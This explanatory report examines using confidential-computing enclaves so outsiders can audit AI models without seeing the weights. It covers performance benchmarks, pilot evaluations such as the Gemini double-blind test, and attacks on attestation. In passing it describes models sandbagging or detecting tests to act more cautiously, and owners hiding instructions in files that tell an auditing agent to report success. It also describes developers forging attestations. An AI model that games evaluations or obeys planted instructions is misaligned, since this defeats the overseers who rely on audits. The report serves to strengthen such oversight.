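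*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of a server with protection on and off. The server had eight B200 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Protection reduced its speed by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with the software as supplied. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 13–27% on other Blackwell machines. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that the delay between tokens rose by between 1% and over 100%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21–30% longer on a single H100, an older chip.

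The three Blackwell studies come from companies that work in confidential computing (Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil), so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they published the high figures too. All three found that encryption does not slow calculation on the chip, and that the delays arise when data or commands cross an encrypted link between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs.

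The slowdown from protection therefore depends heavily on how software sends commands to the GPU. In a simulation by Asad and Grunseid, generating one token took about 181 separate commands from the processor. Protection made this step 2.4 times slower when the processor sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% slower when the GPU had recorded the whole sequence and replayed it on a single command.

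Auditors who want to look inside the model may have to use the slower method of sending commands one at a time. Verma and Drean mention interpretability tools that had to run this way, and in their own tests it added 25–35 percentage points to the overhead. An auditor could accept this, because the most limited kind of company audit already costs at least $300,000, and even doubling the computing bill for a test would be a modest addition.

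Memory is the harder limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated in June 2025 that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters takes up four terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the enclave has to span many chips. Nvidia can protect eight H100 or H200 chips together, but it doesn't encrypt the links between them. On its Blackwell servers it encrypts those links too, again for up to eight chips.

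Eight B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total (8 × 183 gigabytes). Eight of the larger B300 chips have 2.3 terabytes (8 × 288), according to the specifications in Supermicro's *Secure AI*. The two-trillion-parameter model would fit on the B300 server only if compressed to one byte per parameter, with little room left for the text it is processing. Spreading the model over several servers is possible in principle, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this and expect it to be harder with protection on. *AViD Workshop 2026* (May 2026), by the organisers of a workshop on AI verification, said that confidential computing was typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

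Newer hardware should remove this limit. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory according to Nvidia's datasheet, so a four-terabyte model would fill about a fifth of it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling it in the second half of 2026. None of the benchmarks above covers it, so its overhead with a frontier model is unknown.

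### Running the auditor's analysis beside the weights

An enclave that can run a test can also run other programs on the weights. White-box analysis rarely requires the auditor to have a copy of the weights, so the auditor can send code to the enclave and needs to receive only a short report.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued for outside evaluations that look at a model's internals and examined how to keep them secure. Farrell's think tank, Pour Demain, has since proposed a design, which Tinfoil described in June 2026. It would let an auditor record activations, steer the model, compute gradients and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token. Separate controls restrict and monitor whatever leaves the enclave. Pour Demain has also shown that an existing library for this kind of work, made by the UK AI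 Security Institute, can run in a confidential environment. The library's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, notes that it handles models spread over many GPUs and lets auditors run probes while they question the model. (Trials with real developers are the subject of the next section.)

Suppose an auditor who suspects sandbagging uploads 40 sets of test questions and a probe trained to detect deception. The enclave runs the model on the questions, reads the activations and applies the probe. The report might give only the average deception score for each set. This keeps the questions and the probe hidden from the developer, and the activations hidden from the auditor.

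The developer's protection comes mainly from the size of the report. If the enclave lets out 10 kilobytes and the weights take up 2 terabytes, then a dishonest auditor who filled every report with stolen weights would need

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200,000,000 reports.

At one report an hour, leaking the weights through the reports would take nearly 23,000 years. Even if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, leaking them would take 50 million reports. The limit works even if the auditor's code is malicious and nobody has read it, so the auditor can keep the code secret.

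A ten-kilobyte report could still leak small secrets. It can hold about 1,600 words, enough to describe a model's architecture or the main points of a training recipe. A developer worried about those would want a much smaller report, or one in a fixed format with room only for scores.

The same limit makes the auditor's work harder. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each produces a million activations for every token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. A 10-kilobyte report could hold less than 1% of the activations for one token. The auditor has to decide beforehand which summary to ask for, and may not know what to look for until they have seen something odd. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, for example, double negatives set off the deception probes. An auditor who saw only the scores couldn't tell that kind of false alarm from real deception.

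Auditors can avoid some of this by developing and debugging their code on an open-weight model before using it in the enclave. They can also ask for many small reports instead of one, and choose each analysis after seeing the last result, as long as the total stays within an agreed limit. But an investigation that depends on browsing the data will still be slow, and the auditor will miss things they would have noticed with the model on their own machine.

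### Certifying more than a test score

An enclave can also certify some safety claims about how a developer trained a model or what the developer's software does. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that signs statements about stages including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, testing and answering questions. Each statement links the hashes of a stage's inputs to the hashes of its outputs.

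These statements can form a chain. If one statement is that fine-tuning model A on dataset D produced model B, and another is that model B scored 70% on a test, the reader knows how the tested model was made. This could be useful when an auditor fine-tunes a model to expose sandbagging, because the chain would prove that the auditor started from the model the developer had committed to.

Training data was the difficult part. A large dataset doesn't fit in the enclave's memory, so the enclave reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. The machine's owner could swap a record between the moment of hashing and the moment of use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the enclave reads it. An ordinary running hash would come out differently for every reading order, so PAL\*M uses one built on multiplication, where order makes no difference:

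H = h(d<sub>1</sub>, 1) × h(d<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × h(d<sub>n</sub>, n) (mod q)

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the record at position i, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and q is a very large prime. Because h uses the position, the result changes if someone reorders the records on the disk.

Hashing each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which adds little to slow work such as fine-tuning, where PAL\*M's measurements took up at most 2.3% of the time. A single question to Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the system first had to hash the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, but a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. At the same speed, hashing 2 terabytes would take about an hour, which is acceptable once per audit. However, Chantasantitam and colleagues tested only small models on a single H100, and they assume that the weights fit in the GPU's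 memory.

If the program in an enclave is itself secret, an auditor can learn from its measurement only that a program with a certain hash is running. The program might contain a back door, or keep copies of questions that it should delete. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to check such a program without showing it to the auditor. The Cambridge protocol has almost the same name but a different purpose.

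The method needs two enclaves, both running public software. One compiles the secret source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to that of the compiled program. The other runs tools such as security scanners or an AI code reviewer on the same source and signs a statement linking the source's hash to their verdicts. The auditor confirms that both statements contain the same source hash and that the compiled program is the one now running. Model weights are not compiled, so an enclave would test them directly, for instance on how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a prompt.

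Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones. A certificate proves the result of one audit but gives no information about the others. Cryptography can't fix this by itself, so Imamura wants relying parties to specify which checks they require instead of accepting whichever certificates the developer provides.

So far Imamura has built only a small part of the system. This part runs a public security scanner on a Python script inside an enclave and produces a signed verdict. Such scanners look for known types of programming error, and they can't check whether a developer's code does what its safety report describes.

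### Letting an AI read the private material

Answering that kind of question requires a reader with some judgement. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI agent inside the enclave as that reader. Rowstron, who works at ARIA, a British government research agency, tested the idea on software.

The owner of the private files first hashes each of them and gives the list of hashes to the agent, so that nobody can change a file unnoticed during the audit. The outside auditor then asks questions. For each question, the agent can search the files and open any of them, up to a set number of requests. It may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. The agent and the owner's system both sign a running hash of everything the agent reads and every verdict it gives.

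An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits. The 10-kilobyte report in the earlier example could carry 80,000 bits. An auditor couldn't extract a 256-bit encryption key in one session, but four sessions would be enough in theory, so the owner would also have to limit the number of sessions.

Rowstron tried the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. The agent's most useful finding came from an earlier audit of a draft of the Agentic Witnessing paper itself. The agent correctly reported that the code didn't yet contain the limits on the number of questions that the draft described.

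In a second round, Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, and the system correctly flagged every mismatch. Three of the five questions were about the code alone, such as whether it looked complete or used encryption correctly, so those answers should have stayed the same. But 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases and recommends reading the full explanation rather than relying on the one-word verdict. For safety claims, the method therefore suits factual questions ("does the training code ever load this file?") better than matters of opinion ("is this safeguard adequate?").

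The trial also fell short of the design in two ways. Rowstron's computer had no enclave, so the software only imitated one. The agent relied on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that ran outside the simulated enclave, so Google received the material the agent read. An open-weight model could run inside the enclave and keep everything private, but Rowstron judged the small ones much less capable. *Auditor in a box* proposes a similar set-up with an open-weight model, for repeated outside checks on what an AI company does internally.

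The biggest weakness is that the owner of the files can hide instructions to the agent in them. A line in the code could tell it to ignore errors and report success. Rowstron doesn't think anyone can prevent this without stopping the agent from reading the files, and relies on deterrence instead. The hidden instruction would be in the signed record, where a court could find it. But the detailed record is encrypted with the owner's key, so an auditor who suspects a trick would need the owner's cooperation or a court order to read it.

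## What happened when developers let outsiders test models this way?

An enclave can keep two organisations from seeing each other's secrets, but they still have to agree on what it will run. OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, develops an open-source library called PySyft for reaching and enforcing that agreement. Each organisation keeps its secret files on its own server, alongside mock versions with the same format but invented contents. A researcher writes test code using the mock files and submits it with rules about who may receive the results. The code runs on the real files only if their owners review and approve it. The first trials used files that didn't need protection, and in 2026 Google used PySyft with a commercial model.

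### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models, and the institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The trial used an enclave running on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation.

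Writing, reviewing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, talking and reading code. But the same code could run on 5,000 questions as easily as on five, without another review.

The 28 minutes do not include anything that happened before the call. Trask and colleagues had planned to judge the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to get permission to take part, but they gave no figure. Participants complained of too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

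The researcher who wrote the test could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but a frontier developer would want to hide its model's design. Trask and colleagues also warned that a large model spread over many GPUs might leak information through the timing of messages between the GPUs.

The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure. Neither had anything to lose, so it did not show that either would trust the procedure with a real secret.

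### Searching private training data

In another trial, an outside evaluator had to find out whether a model's secret training data covered three biological agents, without reading the data. The agents were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which are fairly harmless and stood in for worse pathogens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, played the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but the UK institute had added a private set with a lot of sensitive information about the three agents.

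The evaluator wrote a keyword search, tried it on mock documents and submitted it through PySyft. The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks a document higher the more often it contains the search term, and gives more weight to terms that are rare in the collection. EleutherAI read and approved the code, inspected the results and released only a summary.

In the results below, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

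| Measure | Search for "influenza" | Search for "RSV" | Search for "subtilis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 21% | 11% | 79% |
| Recall | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| Returned documents as a share of the collection | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

For RSV, the search returned about 60 of 200,000 documents (0.03%). Only about seven of these were relevant, and the search missed four or five other relevant ones. That was good enough because the evaluator only wanted to know whether the collection contained any relevant material. Finding nothing would have been less informative, because a search with 60% recall could easily miss a single document about RSV. EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from just a few such documents.

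EleutherAI could also calculate precision and recall only because it knew which documents were dangerous. In a real audit, nobody would know this. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works on their own data before running it on someone else's.

EleutherAI's documents stayed private in this trial, but EleutherAI could read the evaluator's code and see what the code was searching for. The evaluator also had no proof that the search had run on the promised documents. A dishonest developer could have run the search on a cleaned copy, or changed the summary before releasing it. EleutherAI left this problem to future work.

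### The NIST agreement

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

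The agreement is a plan for research and doesn't commit any developer to a test. The announcement doesn't name a model, a deadline or a first result, and its example measurements cover AI's effects on workers and productivity, not dangerous capabilities. NIST's involvement could still help with the problem that participants in the 2024 trial complained about. If a standards body had already approved a procedure, each new pair of organisations would have less to negotiate.

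### The Gemini evaluations

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out the first evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute carried out the second. AVERI is a non-profit launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who also led the work on the AI Assurance Levels.

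The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been on general release since July 2025. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account of the pilot, notes that Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. Google and OpenMined call it "frontier class", which is generous for a budget model more than a year old. It was still a sensible choice for a first attempt, because it fitted on one GPU and a leak would presumably have harmed Google less than a leak of its best model.

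AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a suite of safety tests by MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Its prompts test whether a model will help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, violent crime, self-harm or hate speech. AVERI used some prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompt writers had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even with members of the groups that set the grading criteria. Singapore's institute wrote its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

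#### Approving code that nobody may read

The simplest use of an enclave for two parties is solving the "millionaires' problem", in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both numbers, prints the name of the richer person and deletes everything. They use attestation to check that the enclave is running that program, then send in their numbers.

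This works because both people can read the program. In a model evaluation, the code may also be secret, because the developer's inference code, which runs the model, contains trade secrets and the evaluator's grading code may reveal how to pass the test. Each side would then have to approve the other's code without reading it, and that code might copy the approving side's secrets out of the enclave.

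In their joint technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues solved this with an allowlist. Even a secret program consists of small, ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, whose source code is public. Each side may black out the sensitive parts of its code as long as those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts follow this rule, and the enclave attests to the result. The other side reads and approves the remaining code, knowing that the hidden parts cannot send data out.

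The list protects the evaluator's questions but doesn't guarantee an honest test. A neural network uses only operations on the list, and so would a small classifier that recognised test questions and switched the model to more cautious answers. A developer could hide such a classifier in the blacked-out code without breaking the rule. The evaluator would have to detect it another way, for example by comparing the answers with those of the public model.

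#### The run

The run used a single 80-gigabyte H100 in Google's cloud and an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. Google's weights were uncompressed, so the test avoided the loss of accuracy in the Cambridge prototype. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the machine. Only AVERI could decrypt the replies, and its staff graded them.

Here the evaluator could read the model's full replies, whereas in the general design only aggregate scores leave the enclave. Full replies let the evaluator spot a badly worded question or an odd refusal. They give the developer slightly less protection, because they hold more data than scores and Google couldn't inspect them. The risk is still small, since 1,000 replies of 4 kilobytes each would total 4 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model's weights.

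Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, but Google couldn't see the replies, so it would have had little way to tell whether the test was going badly.

#### What came out

Nobody has published a score for either evaluation, and the joint report doesn't give the number of prompts or the running time. According to MINT Research, AVERI worked on the pilot in July and August 2026, took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for "our methodology and findings", but it contains no findings about Gemini. Customers and regulators therefore don't know how the model performed.

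The report's figure for encryption overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Even the higher overheads in later benchmarks would have mattered little for a small model and one set of prompts. Trask and colleagues think the bottleneck is the human work on legal agreements and code review. That agrees with the 2024 trial, although they don't say how long this work took in the pilot.

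#### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Gemini's inference code relied on Google's own software, and rewriting it with open-source parts was too much work for a pilot. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor covered by the allowlist. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. Attestation can show that such code stayed the same throughout the test, but not what it does. Google's model server exchanged data with the rest of the system through a channel that works only inside one machine. This makes an accidental leak less likely, but would not by itself stop code deliberately written to leak data.

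The operating system was also a compromise. The design calls for reproducible builds, but nobody outside Google can produce an identical copy of this system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google does publish the source and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process.

Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means evaluators have to trust Google more.

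This last weakness is the most serious. The cloud company in this pilot was also the developer under test, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break them and neither has much reason to. AVERI was trying to hide its questions from Google on machines that Google owned and that ran Google's operating system, and it relied on Google's word that the set-up was genuine. The chip makers' hardware was still an obstacle, and Google could not have read the prompts casually. But an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want to use another company's cloud, or at least have someone else verify the attestation. The 2024 trial came closer to this, since it ran in Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft had no model in the test.

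#### How the accounts differ

Google's announcement mentions none of these weaknesses. In it, Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and say the partners can verify this cryptographically. They mention "a Gemini Flash Lite model" without saying which version. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the version and adds that the replies were also hidden from Google. It too omits the weaknesses, and refers readers to the technical report for details.

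The technical report is much more candid, but it also has gaps. It gives the version of the AILuminate criteria as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. This is a small error, but because the questions are secret, the version number is one of the few ways a reader can identify the test. The report describes how AVERI's evaluation was set up but includes hardly anything about Singapore's beyond the topic of its prompts.

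All of these accounts come from participants or rely on what participants wrote. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for some of its early funding. The accounts may still be accurate, and the authors volunteered the most damaging details. But outsiders can't check them, because the partners published neither a score nor a signed record of the run.

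### Which links did the trials test?

The Gemini evaluations mainly tested the second of the five links in a safety claim, which is whether the model faced the intended questions without its developer having seen them. They did this better than an ordinary API test could, because an API would have delivered the prompts to Google in plain text. To get them in these evaluations, Google would have had to break into its own enclave or hide a leak in the uninspected code.

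They tested only part of the third link, from the score to the report. AVERI graded the replies itself, so Google could not have altered the score before AVERI saw it. But AVERI's staff graded them outside the enclave, so the hardware could at most authenticate the replies, not the marks. With no published score, there is also no public claim to compare with the result.

The first link, the identity of the model, seems to have depended on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues describe how the enclave hashes and signs its software, but they don't describe a published hash of the weights or any comparison with the weights that serve customers. Google supplied the file and knew that a test was taking place. It had little reason to prepare a special version of an old budget model for an unpublished test, but it might have a reason to do so with a new flagship model close to a danger threshold.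 The same gap leaves the fifth link untested, and neither the joint report nor the posts by Google and OpenMined mention whether the enclave included the content filters that customers' requests pass through.

No trial addressed the fourth link, the inference from a low score to low danger. EleutherAI's trial came closest, because a model that never saw material about a pathogen is less likely to know much about it, but the trial examined a search method rather than any model's abilities.

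None of the trials gave an evaluator access to the internals of a secret model. The researcher in 2024 could see GPT-2's architecture, which was already public, and EleutherAI's evaluator could run one search on training data. AVERI sent prompts and read replies, which is black-box access with better secrecy and corresponds to the access at the lowest AI Assurance Level.

PySyft doesn't impose this limit, because it can run any Python code that both sides approve. EleutherAI suggested using it on gradients, activations and weights. But to write code that reads a model's activations, an evaluator has to know something about how its layers fit together, which developers want to hide. Trask and colleagues plan to work on a method that would let evaluators write such code while the architecture stays hidden, and to extend the system to clusters of GPUs that can hold larger models.

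## Can the hardware's word be trusted?

The Gemini evaluations and the 2024 rehearsal both relied on attestation. Nobody can realistically forge the hardware's signature without the key. But the signature is good evidence only if several other things are true, and an auditor usually has to take some of them on trust:

- The chip maker: nobody else can change how the processor behaves or get hold of its signing keys.
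- The machine: nobody has tampered with the hardware.
- The checking software: it rejects an attestation that is false, out of date or incomplete.
- The network path: the auditor's files reach the same enclave that produced the attestation.
- The measured software: the hash covers everything that affects the program, and the program does only what the auditor expects.

Each of these has failed at least once, in research or in a real attack.

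An audit also faces a stronger adversary than ordinary cloud security does. A hospital that keeps patient records in a cloud enclave worries about hackers and rogue technicians, but the cloud company has little to gain from reading the records and risks its business if caught. In an audit, the developer has a stake in the result and may own the machine, as Google did in the Gemini evaluations. It also has skilled engineers and unlimited time with the hardware. Some attacks require administrator rights and physical access, which somewhat reassures a cloud customer, but a developer testing its model in its own data centre already has both.

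### The chip maker

In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how the chip executes instructions. The security blog Unmitigated Risk cites it as an example of a failure on the chip maker's side. The flaw broke the assumption that only AMD can change how an AMD chip behaves. An enclave depends entirely on that assumption, because the chip that isolates the program also measures it and signs the result.

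Schnabl and colleagues suggested running the same audit on several makers' hardware, which makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose a developer has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three makers' enclaves. It would have to break all three to forge a result that they all sign, and the chance of that is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1%. It could read the secret questions by breaking any one of them, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%. An evaluator could run its most sensitive questions on only one machine, but then the other signatures would be for a different test.

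The chances of breaking each maker's enclave may not be independent either. Two of the physical attacks described below worked on both Intel and AMD processors, so a developer that could break one maker's enclave might be able to use the same attack on the other's.

### The machine

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclave memory in autumn 2025. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device used in that attack costs less than 50 euros. The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the newer memory in current servers.

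Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. With one of these keys, they could sign an attestation for any software they liked, whether or not it was running in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs with no protection. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

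This is worse for audits than a leak from one machine, because a developer could extract a key from any suitable server it owned, not just the one running the test, and use it to sign a false audit result. Sealing the test server wouldn't prevent this unless the auditor also checked which chip had signed the result.

A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026 from researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack requires a device costing under $200, control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers overwrote the measurement that an auditor checks, so a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

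In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD wrote that it planned no mitigations for these attacks because its enclaves are not designed to resist physical ones. Intel took the same position in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). This position is defensible for cloud computing, where the operator guards the building, but it is much less reassuring when the operator is the company under audit.

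A fix is also unlikely to come soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Older enclaves on personal computers had better protection but only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte on servers. Auditors can't go back to the older design because 512 megabytes would hold a model of only about 256 million parameters, at two bytes each.

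#### Proving where the machine is

If the hardware can't resist someone with physical access, the auditor needs to know who has that access. Ordinary attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location or owner. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it manages, using the chip's unique identifier. Whoever checks an attestation would then confirm that it came from a chip on the organisation's list, a check that took about five milliseconds in tests. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere would fail this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one chip. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors.

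An auditor can trust these certificates only as far as the organisation that signs them. Sakurai assumes that this organisation keeps attackers away from its machines, and doesn't cover the case where it fails. If the developer signed the certificate, the auditor would learn that the machine was held by the party with the most reason to tamper with it. A neutral cloud company would be a better signer, as would a group such as the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members keep a joint public registry of chips and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that takes work to gather, such as a member seeing the machine in person. That would be a burden for a company with thousands of servers, but not for an audit that uses one or two.

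If the test must happen in the developer's building, the auditor could use a tamper-evident enclosure. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. An auditor could inspect a server, note its chip's identifier, seal the server and then accept attestations only from that chip. The seal would have to resist the developer's engineers for as long as the secrets matter. The workshop's organisers also doubted that attestation alone would be enough against a state that controlled the data centre. They suggested adding evidence from outside the chips, such as measurements of power consumption. These are harder to fake but much coarser, so they might show that a machine was running a large model but not which questions it was answering.

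### The software that checks the attestation

Meta built a system called Private Processing to offer AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, without being able to read the messages. The messages go to enclaves with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Before the launch, the security company Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes several that would have let an attacker pass the attestation check.

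One flaw concerned security updates. The check used the version number that the AMD firmware reported about itself, when it should have used the one in AMD's signed certificate. An attacker who had compromised an old version of the firmware could therefore have passed it off as a new one. Chip makers can fix many flaws with updates, but an auditor benefits only if the check can distinguish a patched machine from an unpatched one.

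Another problem was that the attestation contained no timestamp and no random number chosen by the user's phone. Anyone who broke into one enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them to impersonate it indefinitely. If an auditor's software had the same weakness, a developer could break into one enclave once, perhaps on an old machine in a laboratory, and then fake every later test. Meta fixed both problems before launch.

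Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois found similar weaknesses in systems for running AI models. For *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, the group audited six systems that use enclaves and identified nine classes of failure that kept recurring. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, gives three examples in which the check could pass when it shouldn't have:

- The model that was running did not match the expected one.
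- Nobody had checked the generation settings.
- There was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same computation.

Any of these could ruin a safety test. If the models don't match, the score may belong to a different model. A developer could also choose settings that lower the score on a hard biology test, such as a cap on answer length that stops the model from finishing its reasoning. In the third case, a properly protected processor could be passing the questions to an unprotected GPU.

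An attestation check also achieves nothing if the enclave is switched off. In an experiment published in November 2026, researchers planted fake secrets in prompts to AI hosting companies and waited to see if anyone used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such companies, removed 125 of their endpoints from its list of endpoints covered by a promise to keep no data.

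One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs AI models only in enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that a properly used enclave should have stopped the theft. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems at Phala. The hardware worked as designed, but Phala's customers had assumed that it was protecting their requests.

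The planted secrets, not the attestation, exposed the theft. Evaluators such as SecureBio already put traceable text in their questions, and they have good reason to continue even when they use an enclave.

Auditors can also test the checking software before they send it anything secret. Trail of Bits thinks that testing for misbehaving components and malicious inputs would have revealed many of the WhatsApp issues. An auditor could run similar tests by presenting the wrong model, an old attestation or a server with no protected GPU, and confirming that the software rejects each one. These tests require few resources and no access to the developer's secrets.

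### The network path

Even a genuine, recent attestation doesn't guarantee that the auditor's questions will go to the enclave that signed it. Most systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed such combinations mathematically and found that an attacker could divert a connection to a different server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Sardar then tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's attestation while the user's data went to a malicious server. WhatsApp's system was among those affected, and the vulnerability received a high severity rating. The analysis is public, and a draft from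 the IETF (2026), the body that sets internet standards, points to the files needed to reproduce it.

In an audit, the developer may control the network as well as the machine. It could then show the auditor a valid attestation from an untampered enclave while sending the auditor's questions to another machine. That machine could be running identical software, so the auditor would see nothing wrong in its answers.

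How serious this flaw is depends on what else the attacker can do. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the fault lies in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. It recommends attesting each enclave first and releasing a secret only to those that pass. Sakurai argues that the better protocols, which tie the attestation to the server's own certificate, fail only if a private key leaks from the enclave or from the system that protects it. Unless the enclave's software has weaknesses, such a leak requires a physical attack.

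This is mostly good news for a cloud customer. But a developer that owns the hardware could carry out the physical attack to get the key, then use it to intercept the connection, so an auditor should consider the two weaknesses together. Certificates that show who manages a machine help with both, provided someone other than the developer signs them.

Better protocols are being developed. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that holds back outgoing data until it verifies that the server created its key for the session inside the enclave. The IETF has also set up a working group on attested connections. Sardar (2026) notes that it is the first IETF working group whose charter includes formal analysis, the method that exposed the diversion attacks.

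### The measured software

An auditor needs to know whether anything outside the measurement can change what the software does. In WhatsApp's system, the enclave loaded configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to make the enclave run extra code, for example to record every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in the data that describes the hardware to the operating system. Meta closed both gaps. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 fully and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, which were minor.

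An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything that enters the enclave without affecting the hash. Software for a frontier model has many settings, and some, such as the system prompt, could change a test result without any malicious code.

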